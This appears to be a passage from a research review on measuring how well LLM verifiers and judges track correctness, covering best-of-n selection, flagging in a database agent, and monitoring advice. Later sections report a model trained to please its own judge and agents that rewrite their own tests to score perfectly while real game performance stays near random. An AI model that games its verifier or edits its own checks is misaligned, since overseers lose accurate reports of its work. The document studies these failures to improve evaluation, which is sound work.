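Landesberg suggests that choosing among four responses becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4, and estimates that 0.17 is enough for a quarter of the possible gain. The main result doesn't fit that estimate, since a correlation of 0.27 brought only 21.0% of the possible gain. Measuring the gain directly is safer and takes no extra labels.

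Rescaling the scores with a monotone calibration raised the judges' pooled correlations by about 23% on average, but barely changed the share of the possible gain, which fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### Comparing answers side by side

One way to break ties is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both shares include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad response. The 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference preferred one response are more informative. The side-by-side verdicts were right on about 78.5% of these, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its separate scores didn't show.

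The advantage disappeared when the judge compared every pair among four responses:

| Judge | Prompts | Gain captured, separate scores | Gain captured, all pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all pairs also used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far from its 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts, so it's unclear which method is better. It's worth testing side-by-side judging on the actual task, with the actual number of candidates, before paying for the extra tokens.

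### Hard questions and self-checking

Choosing among several answers could help most on hard problems, where a single answer is usually wrong. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that verifiers rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong answers. The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

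By contrast, stronger solvers' wrong answers were much harder to detect, while their correct answers were only slightly easier to recognise. The accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 75.5% when the same verifier filtered their answers. A verifier that does well on a weak model's answers may therefore do worse on a stronger model's.

Their sampling method is useful for anyone building a bank of answers to test selection. For each problem, they took eight of a solver's answers, four right and four wrong where possible. Where the split is even, a verifier gains nothing by recognising which problems are easy.

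In Lu and colleagues' study of 37 models, self-checking brought the smallest gains and didn't become more useful as models got better at solving problems. Stronger models accepted more of their own wrong answers. One possible reason self-checking didn't become more useful is that some newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so a separate check may catch few additional errors.

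Lu and colleagues' calculation of gain has the same weakness as the pooled correlation. For the verifier that recognises only easy questions, with a cut-off of 0.5, the calculated gain is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Yet resampling until the verifier accepts an answer would gain nothing, because the verifier would accept the first answer to every easy question and no answer to a hard one. Lu and colleagues did check their measure by resampling up to ten times, and the pairs of models with higher calculated gains tended to improve more.

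### Acting only on flagged answers

Some systems don't need a score for every answer. They act only on answers that a check flags as probably wrong, and leave the rest alone. Asadolahi and colleagues derive how often the flags must be right for this to help. Let w be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is the precision of the flags. Let b be the average benefit of demoting a wrong answer, and h the average harm of demoting a correct one. The expected effect of a flag is wb − (1 − w)h, which is positive when

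**w > h / (b + h)**

If demoting a correct answer does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good, more than half the flags must be right for demotion to help overall. If it does nine times as much harm, more than 90% must be right.

The threshold can differ greatly between banks. If the aim is to raise the correlation between stored scores and correctness, the threshold for Haiku's 300 answers is about 94%. In the rebuilt table, demoting one wrong trusted answer raises the correlation from 0.2173 to 0.2190, while demoting one correct answer lowers it to 0.1893, so the harm is 17 times the benefit. Random flags, which are right about 90% of the time, fall below the threshold, and resampling's flags, which were right 95% of the time, are just above it.

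### The database experiment

Asadolahi and colleagues tested flagging in a working agent on the development set of the BIRD benchmark, which contains 1,534 plain-language questions about real databases. The agent writes a query for each question, and the query counts as correct if it returns the same results as the reference query. Before writing each query, the agent retrieves its four most similar past attempts and their self-grades.

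The self-grader accepted 90% of correct queries but also 76% of wrong ones. The agent did worse when it retrieved wrong memories that it trusted. It failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved memories were of this kind, and on 61% when all of them were. The relationship held separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain it.

To correct the self-grades, the researchers lowered the stored score of a query if it met any of three conditions:

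- It produced an error, ran out of time, or gave different results when run twice.
- It returned nothing, or only empty values, when the question called for an answer.
- It searched for a name or other text that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old memory.

These checks need no further call to a model. The researchers ran each agent with two orderings of the questions:

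| Agent | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Memory with self-grades | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The correction added 2.9 percentage points on average, or roughly 45 questions. The 95% intervals for the improvement were 0.2 to 3.6 points for seed 0 and 2.1 to 5.6 for seed 1. Both exclude zero, but two orderings are too few to show how much the benefit usually varies.

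Of the 649 flags, 90% were on wrong queries, while about 46% of all queries were wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks missed most of the wrong queries but don't give the correlation between flags and correctness, so we estimate it here. The flags come from three banks. If each bank held all 1,534 queries, about 2,117 queries were wrong and the checks caught 584 of them, or 28%. If we count unflagged queries as accepted, s is 0.97, f is 0.72, and phi is about 0.36. If the third bank was much smaller than the other two, phi could be as high as 0.46.

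The estimated correlation of 0.36 is below the 0.42 of the best possible panel of GPT-5.4 models, which the same researchers dismiss as inadequate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from banks with very different base rates. Still, the flags seem to have helped even though they didn't track the truth strongly. The correlation is low mainly because the checks flagged only 14% of the queries, and no check that flags so few could exceed about 0.44 in this bank. Precision is more relevant than correlation for a system that acts only on flags.

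Flags could also be less accurate in the database bank than in Haiku's and still improve the stored scores, because about half the database queries were correct. The calculation that gave a threshold of 94% for Haiku's bank gives about 55% here. Flags that were right 90% of the time would improve the scores in the database bank but worsen those in Haiku's.

### Picking the highest score from many answers

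A high correlation on stored answers can also hide rare mistakes that become common once a system searches for high scores. In an imaginary bank of 1,000 answers, 100 are correct and score 0.8, and 890 are wrong and score 0.2. The remaining ten are wrong but unusually convincing, and score 0.95. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.92.

If a system draws answers at random from this population and keeps the one with the highest score, the result depends on how many it draws:

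| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 24 | 72% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 200 | 13% |

At first, more draws increase the chance that at least one answer is correct. Beyond about 24, they mostly increase the chance that a convincing wrong answer is drawn and chosen. Although the verifier hasn't changed, the correlation between score and correctness is −0.97 among the answers chosen from 64 draws, because the ones that scored 0.95 are wrong and nearly all the others are right. A bank of 300 answers would contain about three convincing wrong ones, which would be easy to overlook.

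Noise can also make a search look successful. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a program that scores 99 proposed changes to a system and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If none of the changes is a real improvement and the scoring errors are independent, the program will accept about four of them. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first.

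### Training a model to please its judge

Training can make convincing wrong answers much more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors that the judge could miss.

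After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy, measured by a hidden comparison with the correct answers, had stayed at about 0.20. The results were similar for all three seeds.

Zhou doesn't report the correlation, but the published rates for one seed are enough to calculate it, including for judges that played no part in the training:

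| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Phi, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% → 91% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.22 → 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| The model, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% → 55% | 0.25 → 0.07 |

The model accepted about 96% of its correct answers both before and after training, so the drop in its own phi came from the wrong answers. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it 128 of the trained model's answers, it still accepted 89% of the wrong ones, so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. Training with the same algorithm and data, but rewarding exact matches with the correct answer, left the acceptance share almost unchanged and slightly raised accuracy. This suggests that the judge's scores were the cause.

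There is a limit to how large the gap between acceptance and accuracy can become. In the notation used here, it is

**q − p = (1 − p)f − p(1 − s)**

which can't exceed 1 − p, the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, they began with an accuracy of 76–88%, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The dramatic result comes from a deliberately weakened model. But the same limit implies that hard tasks, where even a strong model is often wrong, leave more room for this kind of failure.

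Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. This works if the judge can solve the problem. Here its own answers were right about 93% of the time, far more often than those of the model whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed. The benefit is likely to be smaller on problems that the judge also often gets wrong.

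### Agents that write their own tests

Some agents can change the verifier as well as the answers. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs to play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could revise both the program and the tests used to score it. The researchers measured real performance in games that the model never saw. GPT-5.5 finished with a perfect score on its own tests for all five games:

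| Game | Score on its own tests | Hidden game score | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

Two of the programs did worse than random play. Because the test scores are all the same, their correlation with the game scores is undefined. The same was true for the judge in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* that returned one score at every level of imbalance. A correlation measured in the first round would also have been of little use by the tenth, because the agent might have rewritten the tests by then.

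Guo and colleagues then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one and rejected it if it was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the check had accepted its program. Average Breakout scores rose for all six models in this part of the study, from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5 and from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each model had three seeds and scores varied widely between them.

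### When to measure again

Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 34 of them, the system's own judgment or a model judge guided the changes. Only ten of the 90 reported both the guiding score and a separate evaluation for the same rounds. These counts are approximate because a language model did much of the coding. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how well a judge agrees with a reference on answers produced after optimization, the kind of answers on which Zhou's judge failed.

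Several events call for a new measurement:

- The answering model has changed, especially if developers trained it on the verifier's scores.
- The system now chooses from more answers per question.
- The verifier has a new prompt, model or set of documents.
- The questions come from a new topic or group of users.
- The acceptance share has risen or fallen noticeably, or the scores have stopped varying.

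A program can continuously monitor the share of answers the verifier accepts, because this needs no labels. A rising share could mean that the answers have improved or that the verifier is accepting more wrong ones, and only new labels can show which.

A small new bank can reveal a serious failure. In Zhou's experiment, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 65% to 91%. With 50 wrong answers before training and 50 after, that increase would be more than three standard errors.

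Labelling equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers is efficient when the verifier accepts nearly everything, but the correlation then has to be weighted by how common each kind is. Let c be the share of accepted answers that are correct and d the share of rejected ones. Then p = qc + (1 − q)d, and

**phi = (c − d) × √(q(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p))**

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of answers, and a person labels 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. If 30 of the accepted answers and 10 of the rejected ones are correct, p is 0.28 and phi is 0.13. Computing phi directly from the 200 labelled answers would give 0.25, almost twice as much.

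The questions should be new each time, and if developers use the results to choose between versions of a system, they shouldn't also report those results as evidence that the chosen version is better. Even showing an agent its audit scores may do harm. When Guo and colleagues revealed the scores from their hidden check, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.3 in Breakout instead of 15.2, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 14.4 either way.
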